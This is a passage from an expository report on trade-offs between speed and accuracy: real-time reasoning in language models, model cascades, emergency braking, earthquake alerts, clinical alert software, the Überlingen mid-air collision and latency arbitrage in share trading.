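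Their own design, AgileThinker, runs two models in parallel. One plans by reasoning at length about the game as it stood when the reasoning began. Towards the end of each step, the other reads that unfinished reasoning and the latest state of the game, then picks a move. AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as difficulty rose. But planning alone did better when the snake game allowed 32,000 tokens per step, scoring 0.96 to AgileThinker's 0.83.

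AgileThinker also did best in all three games when Wen and colleagues used a real clock, but each step lasted six minutes, which is very slow for a task such as crossing a road. The design also needs access to a model's reasoning while the model is producing it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not provide that access, so the main experiments used DeepSeek's models.

### Training against the clock

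AgileThinker adds a second model to make up for training in a world that waits. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, changed the training instead. They took Qwen3-4B, a small model, and trained it on the games *Frogger* and *Snake* with this loop:

1. The game gives the model its current state, and the model starts reasoning.
2. The game waits for a fixed interval, which Schneider and colleagues measure in tokens.
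3. If the model has produced an action, the game carries it out. Otherwise the game goes on without one.
4. The game moves to its next state, and the loop starts again.

In ordinary training, step 2 lasts until the model has finished, so it can never be late.

The first of their three techniques is to have the model practise in this loop. The second is to insert each new game state into the model's reasoning as soon as it occurs, because a model that has been reasoning for three steps may be planning around cars that have since moved. The third is to start training with intervals of 1,600 tokens and gradually shorten them, so that the model can learn to play well before it has to play quickly.

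Schneider and colleagues added the techniques one at a time in *Snake*. The scores below are shares of the maximum reward on tasks like those in training and on a task the model had never practised.

| Training | Practised tasks, 200 tokens per step | Practised tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
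| Real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Plus new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Plus gradually shorter intervals | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Real-time practice made the biggest difference. New states helped most when the model had time to use them, and the gradual schedule helped most on practised tasks under heavy time pressure. On the new task with 50 tokens per step, the schedule added only three points, so some of what the model learned from it may not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

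Across both games, cutting the interval from 400 tokens to 50 reduced the fully trained agent's reward on practised tasks by 18%. The agent trained in an environment that waited for it to act lost at least 97%, but it had never faced time pressure in training. A fairer comparison is with an agent that Schneider and colleagues trained to answer within a fixed token limit, which lost 43%.

In an unfamiliar *Frogger* task with 50 tokens per step, the agent trained without a clock lost every game because it was still reasoning when a car hit it. The agent with the fixed limit always moved in time but lost 76% of its games through bad moves. The fully trained agent won 69% of its games and lost the rest either by reasoning too long or by making bad moves.

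The experiments used a single small model and simple games on small grids. The gradual schedule also depends on slowing the world down during training, which is possible in a simulator but not on a busy road.

### Passing on the hard cases

A cascade gets some of the benefit of a slow model without using it on every case. A fast model handles each case first and sends those where its confidence is low to the slow model. If the fast model takes one second, the slow one takes ten, and a tenth of the cases are sent on, the average time is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 seconds. The cases sent on take 11 seconds, one second longer than if they had gone straight to the slow model.

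A cascade therefore depends on recognising the hard cases. Barazandeh and colleagues sorted their laboratory decisions using two simple rules, each of which accepts or rejects a sample based on its quality readings. Both rules made the best choice in 79.6% of cases, exactly one did in 17.9%, and neither did in 2.5%. On the cases where neither did, Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 17 to 28% for Haiku and Sonnet in their fast modes. A cascade that used Opus only where the two rules disagreed would catch the 17.9% but miss all of these hardest cases, because the rules agree when both are wrong. Similarly, a cascade that used Opus only when a fast model was unsure would miss cases where the fast model was confident but wrong.

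Hard cases also take longer, which matters when there is a deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues replayed 1,200 decisions with a limit of 2.1 seconds, after which the laboratory rejected the sample automatically. When Haiku was allowed to reason, about 45% of its answers arrived in time. These on-time answers improved on automatic rejection by an average of 0.05 points, while the late ones would have improved on it by 0.25. Nearly all the on-time answers had involved no reasoning.

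Measuring quality and speed separately would have overstated the value of reasoning. The average answer was worth 0.16 points and 45% of answers arrived in time, which would give a value of about 0.073, but the answers that arrived in time delivered only 0.023. Even after Barazandeh and colleagues allowed for differences between kinds of case, the separate measurements predicted about twice the value that reasoning delivered.

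A laboratory can avoid the wait in a cascade by asking for a fast answer and a reasoned one at the same time and using the reasoned one if it arrives before the deadline. On recorded answers, this scored slightly higher than the better single mode, by 0.0077 points per decision, but cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. A live trial was inconclusive.

### What a faster reply costs

Faster output from the same model also costs more. Barazandeh and colleagues paid twice the standard price per token for accelerated output from Opus 5.5. Whether the premium was worth paying depended on the deadline. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, Sonnet in its fast mode delivered the most value, while from 4 seconds accelerated Opus delivered the most. From 10 seconds, standard Opus came within 0.02 points of accelerated Opus.

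The delay-error rule can express that last gap in money. Suppose a standard reply costs one cent and an accelerated one costs two. At a 10-second deadline, the accelerated reply gains at most 0.02 points, where one point is the value of accepting a good sample. The extra cent is therefore worth spending only if accepting a good sample is worth more than 50 cents, a threshold that a laboratory with expensive samples would easily exceed.

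Providers can charge for speed partly because customers share machines. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics chip and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The chip's total output tripled, from 140 to 438 tokens a second, which makes each token cheaper to produce. But each answer that used reasoning was generated at half the speed, and the share that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. Answers without reasoning were only seven tokens long, and all still met the deadline.

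## Where is there no time for a person to decide?

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about six metres in the 213 milliseconds that Woods and colleagues' subjects took to press a button. If the driver is looking at a phone, the car covers another 28 metres for every second before they look up. In this and other emergencies, speed matters in absolute terms. Some emergencies allow a minute or an hour, and the more time there is, the more the result depends on what people do after the machine has finished.

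### Emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system uses a camera, a radar or both to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left before impact. If that time gets too short and the driver has not braked hard enough, the car brakes. Typically, learned models recognise the vehicle or pedestrian, and fixed thresholds determine when to brake.

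The largest study of the results is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). PARTS matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Because it didn't know how far each car had travelled, it used the number of times other drivers hit the car from behind as a stand-in. If cars without the system hit the car in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 51 times, the system has cut such crashes by 49%.

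That is close to the actual estimate of 49.1%. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal ones. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems cannot always handle. The estimate for all crashes rose from 45.5% in cars from model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in those from 2021–2023. The reductions may be larger when the system is on, since PARTS knew which cars had it but not whether it was switched on.

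Automatic braking for pedestrians cut injury crashes by much less, 8.5% (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). A pedestrian is smaller than a car and can step into the road from behind a parked van, so the system probably gets a weaker signal and has less time to react.

Warning the driver prevents fewer crashes than braking automatically. *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) compared severe frontal crashes among General Motors cars of the same models. Cars that only warned of a collision crashed about as often as cars with no system, while those that also braked had 11% fewer frontal crashes. Only about a quarter of such crashes are the kind that braking systems address, so Flannagan and colleagues estimated that braking reduced that kind by about 45%. The braking cars had radar as well as a camera, so better sensing may explain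 part of the difference. PARTS found a similar pattern with lane departures. Warnings alone did not significantly reduce the number of cars running off the road, while systems that also steered reduced it by 4 to 5%.

### When a car brakes for nothing

Flannagan and colleagues also followed 1,021 Cadillacs for a year and nearly 12 million miles. The cars braked automatically, or strengthened the driver's own braking, about once every 10,000 miles. An earlier study of collision warnings had counted a warning roughly every 70 miles. More than half of the braking events happened at 10 mph or less and lasted no more than 0.08 seconds, so many drivers may not have felt them. Drivers kept the system fully on for 96% of their driving time.

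The recordings did not show whether each braking event was necessary. Flannagan and colleagues therefore looked for places where a car braked repeatedly, which might mean that a sign or a bridge was triggering the brakes by mistake. They found 55 such places, mostly driveways and car parks, and none where two different cars had braked.

Other cars have a worse record. In April 2024 NHTSA stepped up an investigation of Honda CR-Vs and Accords that drivers said had braked with nothing in the way. It had linked 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents to the possible defect. The investigation covered about 3 million vehicles and 2,876 complaints, according to CBT News. A separate NHTSA investigation of 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports covered 475 incidents, three crashes and eight injuries. That is about one complaint per 1,000 vehicles in the first case and one incident per 620 in the second.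 Complaints can't give the true rate of unneeded braking, because many drivers never complain and some complain about justified braking.

Unneeded braking could also distort PARTS's estimate. A car that stops for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, but PARTS treats those hits as unrelated to the braking system, so its method would count the additional hits as extra driving. If the system raised them by 5%, the true reduction in rear-end crashes would be about 47% instead of 49%.

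This trade-off is harder at higher speeds. A car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h. To avoid a stationary obstacle, it must start braking 0.9 seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle at the lower speed, and 1.7 seconds before at the higher one. The system therefore has to decide earlier, when an attentive driver might still be about to steer round the obstacle.

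American carmakers and their regulator, NHTSA, disagree about how strict the requirements for automatic emergency braking should be. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes a rule requiring new cars to avoid any collision in track tests at up to 100 km/h and to pass two tests for false activation. According to Automotive Fleet, the carmakers' trade association argued that the rule would make braking erratic and cause more rear-end crashes. The association also pointed out that only one car in NHTSA's own tests had met the stopping requirements.

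Carmakers have improved quickly under a standard that is easier to meet than the federal rule. IIHS, an American insurers' institute, rated 22 of 30 vehicles good or acceptable in a new higher-speed test, after only three of the first ten small SUVs did that well (*Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, 2025). A car can earn those ratings by making a crash much less severe, but the federal rule requires it to avoid the crash. The rule's deadline is September 2029, though Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) say in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a government freeze have left it unclear whether the rule will take effect and in what form.

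### A second of thought or a second of warning

An earthquake sends out fast, weak P-waves, followed by slower S-waves that do most of the damage. A warning system tries to detect the P-waves and alert people before the S-waves reach them. Google does this with the motion sensors in Android phones. When a phone lying still detects shaking, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which combines signals from many phones to estimate the earthquake's location and strength. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years.

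It is hard to tell from the first few seconds of data how large an earthquake will become, but waiting for more data shortens the warning. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that in the magnitude 6.2 earthquake off Türkiye in April 2025, Google's first alert went out 8.0 seconds after the earthquake began. S-waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they had already gone about 28 kilometres, and anyone closer than that got no warning. One more second of analysis would have extended that radius by 3.5 kilometres and increased the area without warning by 27%.

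The people who most need a warning therefore get the shortest one. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, a detailed study of the same earthquake, reports a median warning of 56 seconds before weak shaking. People who felt moderate to strong shaking got between a few seconds and 20 seconds, according to Stogaitis. That can still be enough time to get off a ladder, drop to the floor and take cover.

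Google reduces the trade-off by updating its magnitude estimate as data arrive. The first estimate gives people nearby the most warning, and later ones can extend the alert to people further away, who have more time before the shaking arrives. The median error of the first estimate has also fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 magnitude units in three years. Because magnitude is logarithmic, this means the median error in the size of the ground motion fell from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 1.8.

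Overestimating the magnitude alarms people who are in no danger. In the 2025 earthquake, 99% of the alerts were correct, and people seem to forgive the others. Among users who answered Google's survey after receiving an alert and feeling nothing, 79% still called it very helpful. (People who bother to answer a survey may be more enthusiastic than the rest.)

Underestimating an earthquake can be far worse. During the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, Google sent 500,000 of its milder notifications when it should have sent 10 million urgent ones, according to Android Authority's *Google admits Android's earthquake alerts failed ahead of deadly quake* (2025). Only the urgent alert takes over the screen and makes a loud sound, which matters when people are asleep. None of these accounts measures how many injuries the alerts prevented.

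### Cutting off a hacked computer

An intruder who breaks into one computer usually tries to reach others on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time this takes "breakout time", and its *2025 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal groups at 48 minutes in 2024 and the fastest case at 51 seconds. (CrowdStrike sells software that responds to such attacks, and its figures come from its own cases.) Someone reading the alerts might be able to respond within 48 minutes without automation, but not within 51 seconds.

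Security software can respond to a suspected attack by isolating the affected computer, blocking all its connections except the one to the security team. The software may use fixed rules, a learned model or both. The team can easily restore the connections remotely, but the amount of disruption in the meantime depends on the computer.

Suppose an intruder left alone would do 100,000 dollars of damage, and wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs 200 dollars in lost work. Isolating the laptop is worthwhile if the chance of a real intrusion is above 200/100,200, or 0.2%. If the machine is a server that runs a hospital's test results and wrongly isolating it costs 50,000 dollars, the chance must be above 33%. A company can sensibly let software isolate laptops on slight suspicion and require a person's approval for the server. An attacker who learns what triggers isolation could also trigger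 it deliberately to shut the server down.

The case for automatic isolation rests mostly on this reasoning. Vendors rarely publish how often their products isolate the wrong machine, so the benefit is harder to verify than it is for emergency braking. A fault in the security software can do much more harm than wrongly isolating one machine, as CrowdStrike's July 2024 outage showed.

### Minutes saved and patients saved

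When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can remove it with a thin tube. These blockages cause 30 to 40% of strokes due to clots but 90% of deaths within six months of such strokes, according to *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software*. A machine-learning model can look for the blockage as soon as the scan is done and send an alert with the images to the whole team's phones, though doctors still decide whether to operate.

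Youngran Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested such software at four hospitals around Houston, with 443 patients. The hospitals switched it on one after another in random order, so the researchers could compare each hospital before and after while allowing for gradual improvement everywhere. With the software, the time from a patient's arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 11.2 minutes. Diagnostic Imaging reported that about ten of those minutes were saved after the scan began. Kim and colleagues thought the shared messaging may have let staff do tasks in parallel, so faster reading of the scan may explain only part of the time saved.

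The trial did not find that more patients recovered their independence. The odds ratio was 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, so the software could have more than halved the odds of recovery or quadrupled them. Sunil Sheth, a co-author, said in Medical Xpress (2023) that nearly 2 million brain cells die every minute the blockage remains, and that the trial showed a clinically meaningful improvement. That improvement was in treatment times, and the benefit to patients is inferred from other evidence that earlier treatment works better.

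The inference is reasonable, but a trial of this size could hardly have confirmed it. If 11 minutes raised the share of patients who regain independence from 40% to 42%, a simple trial would need about 19,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Later studies also found faster treatment, but they compared patients before and after a hospital adopted the software, so other changes may have contributed. Among 970 patients at a Swedish hospital, the median time from scan to procedure fell from 47 minutes to 35, according to *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*. In *Non-Contrast Computed Tomography-Based Triage and Notification for Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke*, patients had the procedure 30 minutes sooner, and the share with a good outcome rose from 26% to 40%. With only 84 patients before and 48 after, though, the rise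 in good outcomes could be due to chance. The time to a clot-dissolving drug did not change significantly, perhaps because doctors can give the drug without first finding a large blockage.

Faster decisions may save the most time in small hospitals that have to send patients elsewhere. Koszarska, Kotlińska and colleagues studied 95 patients at five Polish hospitals that could not transmit scans (*AI-based software to support mechanical thrombectomy transfer decision*). Patients waited a median of 104 minutes before leaving, and about 50 of those minutes fell between the scan and the decision to treat. An instant decision would still leave about 54 minutes, much of which depends on factors such as ambulances. The software detected only 81% of the blockages, so a hospital that waited for an alert would have delayed the patients with missed blockages.

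### Alerts that doctors already had, or did not need

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, develops over hours. Many hospitals use machine-learning models to search patients' records for early signs. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a model from the medical-records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It raised alerts in 18% of stays yet missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

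The model identified 183 patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all those with sepsis. This figure is more informative because even an early alert saves no time when the patient is already on antibiotics.

A rival system, TREWS, looks better. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,877 patients at five hospitals, all flagged by the system before they received antibiotics. It compares patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed within that time. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the first group was 3.3 percentage points less likely to die in hospital.

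Adams and colleagues did not randomly assign patients to quick or slow responses, so some of the gap may reflect busier wards or patients whose symptoms were harder to recognise. The Epic study measured accuracy and the Adams study measured deaths, so their results do not directly show which system is better. They still show why a hospital should measure the time from alert to antibiotic before paying for an earlier alert.

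### What a fast system needs

| System | Time available | What the machine does | Measured benefit | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | A second or two | Brakes the car | 49% fewer rear-end crashes | True rate of unneeded braking unknown |
| Earthquake alerts, Türkiye 2025 | Seconds to 150 seconds | Alerts phones | Effect on injuries unknown | 1% of alerts wrong |
| Isolating computers | 51 seconds to 48 minutes or more | Cuts network connections | No independent estimate | Seldom published |
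| Stroke software, Houston | Minutes to hours | Alerts the medical team | 11.2 minutes saved; effect on recovery unclear | 19% of blockages missed in the Polish study |
| Epic's sepsis model | Hours | Alerts staff | None shown | 88% of flagged patients did not have sepsis |

Emergency braking has the best evidence partly because its task is narrow. A solid object closing at speed is a clearer sign of a crash than a slightly raised temperature is of sepsis, and braking completes the response, whereas a sepsis alert only starts an investigation. Unnecessary braking is usually only a nuisance, at least when the driver behind is paying attention. But if the car braked as often as it gave warnings, once every 70 miles, drivers would probably switch the system off.

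Automatic braking also leaves a record that people outside the company can check. Police write a report when two cars collide, so PARTS could count the crashes that still happened, and drivers could complain to a regulator when their cars braked unnecessarily. By contrast, many hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model before Wong and colleagues published their count of its mistakes.

### When a person contradicts the machine

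Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS that has most of these advantages. It follows fixed rules and has one task. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their TCAS units exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then fly the manoeuvres themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in their 2004 report:

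- 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend.
- 36 seconds before, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
- 29 seconds before, the controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev, whose crew kept descending.

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft went down together and collided. All 71 people on board died.

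The controller was working alone at two workstations, with his main telephone line and part of his own collision-warning system out of service for maintenance, and he noticed the conflict late. His instruction would still probably have kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing had stayed level, and so would the TCAS commands if both crews had followed them. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. If the Tupolev's crew had done nothing, the Boeing would have passed beneath them.

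The controller could not have corrected the mistake in time either. TCAS did not send its commands to his screen, and he did not hear the Boeing's crew report their descent 13 seconds before the impact. He thought he had solved the problem and had turned to another aircraft.

The investigators found that the rules on whom to obey were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS command even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. A controller who learns of the command must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over.

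## What does being faster than rivals earn in markets, and who pays for it?

Unlike emergency braking, which helps a driver whether or not other cars have it, a fast trading program is worth its cost mainly when other programs are slower. On the London exchange, a lead of a few microseconds was often enough to win a race. The steps of a single race show why firms pay for so small a lead.

### How a race works

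Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Suppose a share is worth £10.00. A dealer, a firm that makes its living by posting such offers, is willing to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 and to buy 1,000 at £9.99. Investors who want to trade immediately accept one of these prices, and the dealer earns a penny a share. Traders call the two-pence gap the spread.

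An offer stays in the book until someone accepts it or the dealer cancels it. If the share's value suddenly rises to £10.05, the offer to sell at £10.01 becomes a stale quote, one that no longer matches what the share is worth. A race then begins:

1. The price of a share-index contract jumps in Chicago. Every fast program sees the jump at almost the same moment and calculates that the London share is now worth about £10.05.
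2. The dealer's program sends a message to cancel the offer at £10.01. Rival programs send orders to buy at £10.01, usually marked to expire if the exchange cannot fill them at once.
3. The exchange puts the messages in a queue and processes them one at a time.
4. If a rival's order comes first, the rival gets 1,000 shares for £40 less than they are worth. The other rivals receive a notice that their orders have expired, and the dealer receives one that it was too late to cancel. If the cancellation comes first, all the rivals fail.

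Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. It requires no private information or clever analysis, since everyone can see the jump in Chicago and knows what it means. The dealer will usually lose the race even if it is as fast as everyone else. With four equally fast rivals, its message is one of five, so it arrives first only 20% of the time.

### Why competition does not remove the prize

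Dealers have to recover these losses from somebody. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, sets out the condition for breaking even. If all jumps in value are the same size, it simplifies to

investor trades × half the spread = jumps × (size of a jump − half the spread)

The left side is what dealers earn from investors, and the right side is what the winners of races take from stale quotes. Suppose investors make 100 trades a day of 1,000 shares each, and the value jumps by 5 pence ten times a day. Half the spread must then be 0.45 pence. Investors pay about £455 a day, all of which goes to the firms that compete in the races. (The model leaves out every other reason for a spread, so without races the spread would be zero.)

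This equation does not include reaction time. If every firm became twice as fast, there would still be ten jumps of 5 pence a day, and investors would still pay £455. Competition normally reduces profits because rivals offer customers better prices. In a race, rivals compete on speed instead, which affects who gets the money but not how much there is.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim made this argument in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, using data on two investments that track the same index of American shares, a futures contract and a fund. Their prices briefly diverge when one moves before the other. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, the median duration of these opportunities to profit fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while their profitability stayed the same. Aquilina and colleagues report that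 this one trade was worth about 75 million dollars a year.

Firms keep spending on speed when the prize for being fastest does not shrink. Budish notes that Spread Networks spent 300 million dollars on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. In the model, firms keep joining the race until the total cost of fast equipment equals the prize. If that equipment costs each firm £91 a day, five firms can share the daily prize of £455 and none makes a profit. Their total spending on speed then equals what investors pay.

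Budish, Cramton and Shim blame exchange rules for the race to trade faster. When a computer processes messages one at a time, somebody must be first, even if everyone acts at the same instant. They propose processing orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second, so that firms would have to compete on price.

### Counting the losers

For years nobody knew how much money these races involved. Ordinary market data record only successful trades and cancellations, so researchers could see who won a race but not whether anyone else took part. Aquilina and colleagues instead used messages that the London Stock Exchange had to give Britain's financial regulator. The data cover 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages on the shares of 350 large companies. They identify the losers because they include the exchange's replies to firms whose orders had expired or whose cancellations came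 too late.

Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race only if at least two participants acted on the same offer, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first for its sender to be responding to it. The window for this was the exchange's processing time plus the fastest firm's reaction time. It was usually about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

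They found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies. Messages arriving at random would produce fewer than four such clusters a day, even with the longest window, so coincidence cannot explain so many races. The races in a typical FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

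The winner of an average race gained only about £2, or half the smallest price step the exchange allows. In about a fifth of races, the winner's trade was losing money a second later, so winners took some risk, though much less than most traders do.

Six firms won 82% of the races and lost 87%, since several of them usually competed in the same race and only one could win. Firms won about 90% of races by trading on a stale quote and 10% by cancelling one. The top six did about 80% of the trading on stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, so on balance they took money from slower firms. Four of the six specialised in trading on stale quotes, taking five times as many as they left for others.

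Speed gave dealers little protection. When their own quotes were at stake, the top six tried to cancel during the race about 35% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. But dealers in both groups lost money on trades in races, with losses of 1.7 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) for the top six and 1.9 for the rest. Outside races, dealers earned about 0.2 basis points.

Aquilina and colleagues added up the winnings from races and divided them by the value of all trading outside races. The result, 0.53 basis points, works like a small tax of 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase, or £53,400 on a billion pounds of trading. Investors paid just over 3 basis points, measured as half the spread, to trade immediately. That cost would fall by about 17% if dealers no longer lost money in races and competition made them pass on the whole saving.

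These figures depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

| Longest gap between messages | Races a day per FTSE 100 share | Share of all trading | Cost to other trading | Possible cut in the cost of trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.22 basis points | 7% |
| Main estimate (about 200 microseconds) | 537 | 21% | 0.53 basis points | 17% |
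| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.92 basis points | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 1.31 basis points | 42% |

A short window misses races between firms with unequal equipment, and a long one may include firms that were reacting to something else. Any window misses firms that saw they had already lost and sent no message. The 17% is therefore a reasonable middle figure, but the true figure could easily be half or double that.

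The main estimate implies total winnings of about £60 million a year in Britain. Applying the same rate to share trading worldwide gives about $5 billion, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This assumes other exchanges resemble London's in 2015. In the United States, the same shares trade on many more venues, so a price change on one can make quotes stale on all the others, and the true rate there could well be higher. The worldwide figure also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures.

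Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* (2014) popularised the claim that the market is rigged, while a lobbyist for fast traders called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both claims. Latency arbitrage costs too little to matter to a family's retirement savings, but it is a regular expense for large funds and a good source of income for a handful of firms.

### The case for fast traders

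Fast traders can fairly reply that computers made trading much cheaper. A human dealer can't watch hundreds of shares at once, so they have to leave a wide spread in case something changes. A program can revise all its quotes whenever news arrives, so it risks less on each trade and can charge less.

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied what happened when the New York Stock Exchange automated the publication of its best prices in 2003, switching shares over in stages. The change helped trading programs more than human traders, and spreads narrowed as a result, mainly in the shares of large companies. Because shares switched at different times, the improvement is unlikely to be just part of a general trend.

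Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading cut costs, but add that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when races were still a matter of milliseconds or longer. Those early savings therefore don't justify the later gains in speed.

Fast traders also help keep prices up to date. Jonathan Brogaard, Hendershott and Ryan Riordan found in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014) that fast firms tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. But sniping would produce part of the same pattern. A firm that buys a stale offer just before the price rises has traded in the right direction, even though the dealer was about to correct the price anyway.

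Weather provides a more direct test of whether the fastest firms' lead benefits anyone else. Rain and snow disrupt the microwave links between Chicago and New York, temporarily removing the advantage of firms that use them. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020) that trading costs fell during these disruptions. If the lead had been helping dealers keep spreads narrow, costs should have risen.

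The two sets of results are compatible. Replacing a person with a program gave dealers far better control of their quotes, and some of the benefit reached investors. Once everyone uses programs, getting a few microseconds faster helps snipers at least as much as dealers, and dealers have to set spreads wide enough to cover what they lose to snipers.

### Reading the news first

A program can hardly misread a price jump in Chicago, which is just a number, but a fast reader may misread a news story. Suppose a story will move a share's price by 10 basis points in one direction. A program that trades instantly but reads the story correctly only 70% of the time earns an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 basis points. A slower reader is right 95% of the time but starts when only 2 basis points of the move remain, and earns at most 1.8. The fast program would still earn more if it were right only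 60% of the time. When rivals are fast, a careful reader can miss so much of the price move that a quicker, less accurate reading earns more.

In *First to "Read" the News* (2020), Bastian von Beschwitz, Donald Keim and Massimo Massa studied how computer readings of news affect share prices. The data company RavenPack sells computer-generated scores for how relevant a news story is to a company and whether it is good or bad for the share. RavenPack later improved its software and rescored its old stories, which revealed errors in the original scores. This let the researchers compare relevant stories that the software had originally marked as relevant with those it had wrongly marked as less relevant. Since the stories in both groups were relevant, a difference in how quickly the market reacted would come from the scores.

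Prices and trading volumes responded faster to the stories with correct scores. Wrong scores also moved prices, but the distortions were small and soon disappeared. Trading costs rose around the scored stories, probably because dealers were wary of trading with someone who had read the news first. The study suggests that a misread headline is unlikely to do lasting damage, unlike the software failure at Knight Capital in 2012. But it also suggests that much of the buyers' gain from these scores came from getting information seconds before everyone else.

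Cheap early signals could do more harm by discouraging careful research. Jérôme Dugast and Thierry Foucault show how in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (2018), using a theoretical model in which rough signals arrive before accurate ones. Suppose a share costs £100 and will turn out to be worth either £110 or £90, with equal odds. A headline points to the right value 70% of the time, while a day of research reveals it for certain.

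- If nobody trades on the headline, a researcher can trade at £100 and make £10 a share.
- If programs trade on a favourable headline, they push the price to £104 straight away. The researcher then makes £6 a share when the headline was right and £14 when it was wrong, an average of £8.40.

If the research costs £9 for each share traded, it is worth doing in the first case but not in the second. The price would then stay at £104 until the company's results came out, whereas research would have moved it to £110 or £90 within a day. Cheap headline-reading therefore makes the price more accurate on the first day but less accurate afterwards. Faster information does not always have this effect, because research costing only £5 a share would still be worth doing.

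### Where language models fit in

Language models are far better at interpreting a news story than the scoring software of the 2010s. But systems such as TradingAgents, which takes over four minutes to make a decision, are much too slow for a race on an exchange. They compete instead with analysts who take hours to read a company's accounts.

Whether models can beat those analysts is still hard to tell. Xia and colleagues searched for studies of trading systems published up to the end of September 2026 and found 80 that had tested a complete system, mostly on past or simulated prices. Only 50 of the 80 reported keeping their training and test periods properly separate in time. Without that separation, a model may appear to predict events that it has already read about. Only 48 reported guarding against a sample made up of companies that survived, and 47 explained how their simulated orders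 were carried out. The last point matters most for a slow system, because a simulation can let it buy at a price that had vanished minutes before it decided. (Some studies may have taken these precautions without reporting them.)

In Dugast and Foucault's terms, language models could make prices either more or less informative. They make it cheaper to react to a headline, which would reduce the reward for research. They also make research cheaper, since a model can check a company's claim against years of filings in minutes. If the cost of research in the example fell from £9 to £5, research would be profitable again, even after programs had traded on the headline.

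### When shops reprice at different speeds

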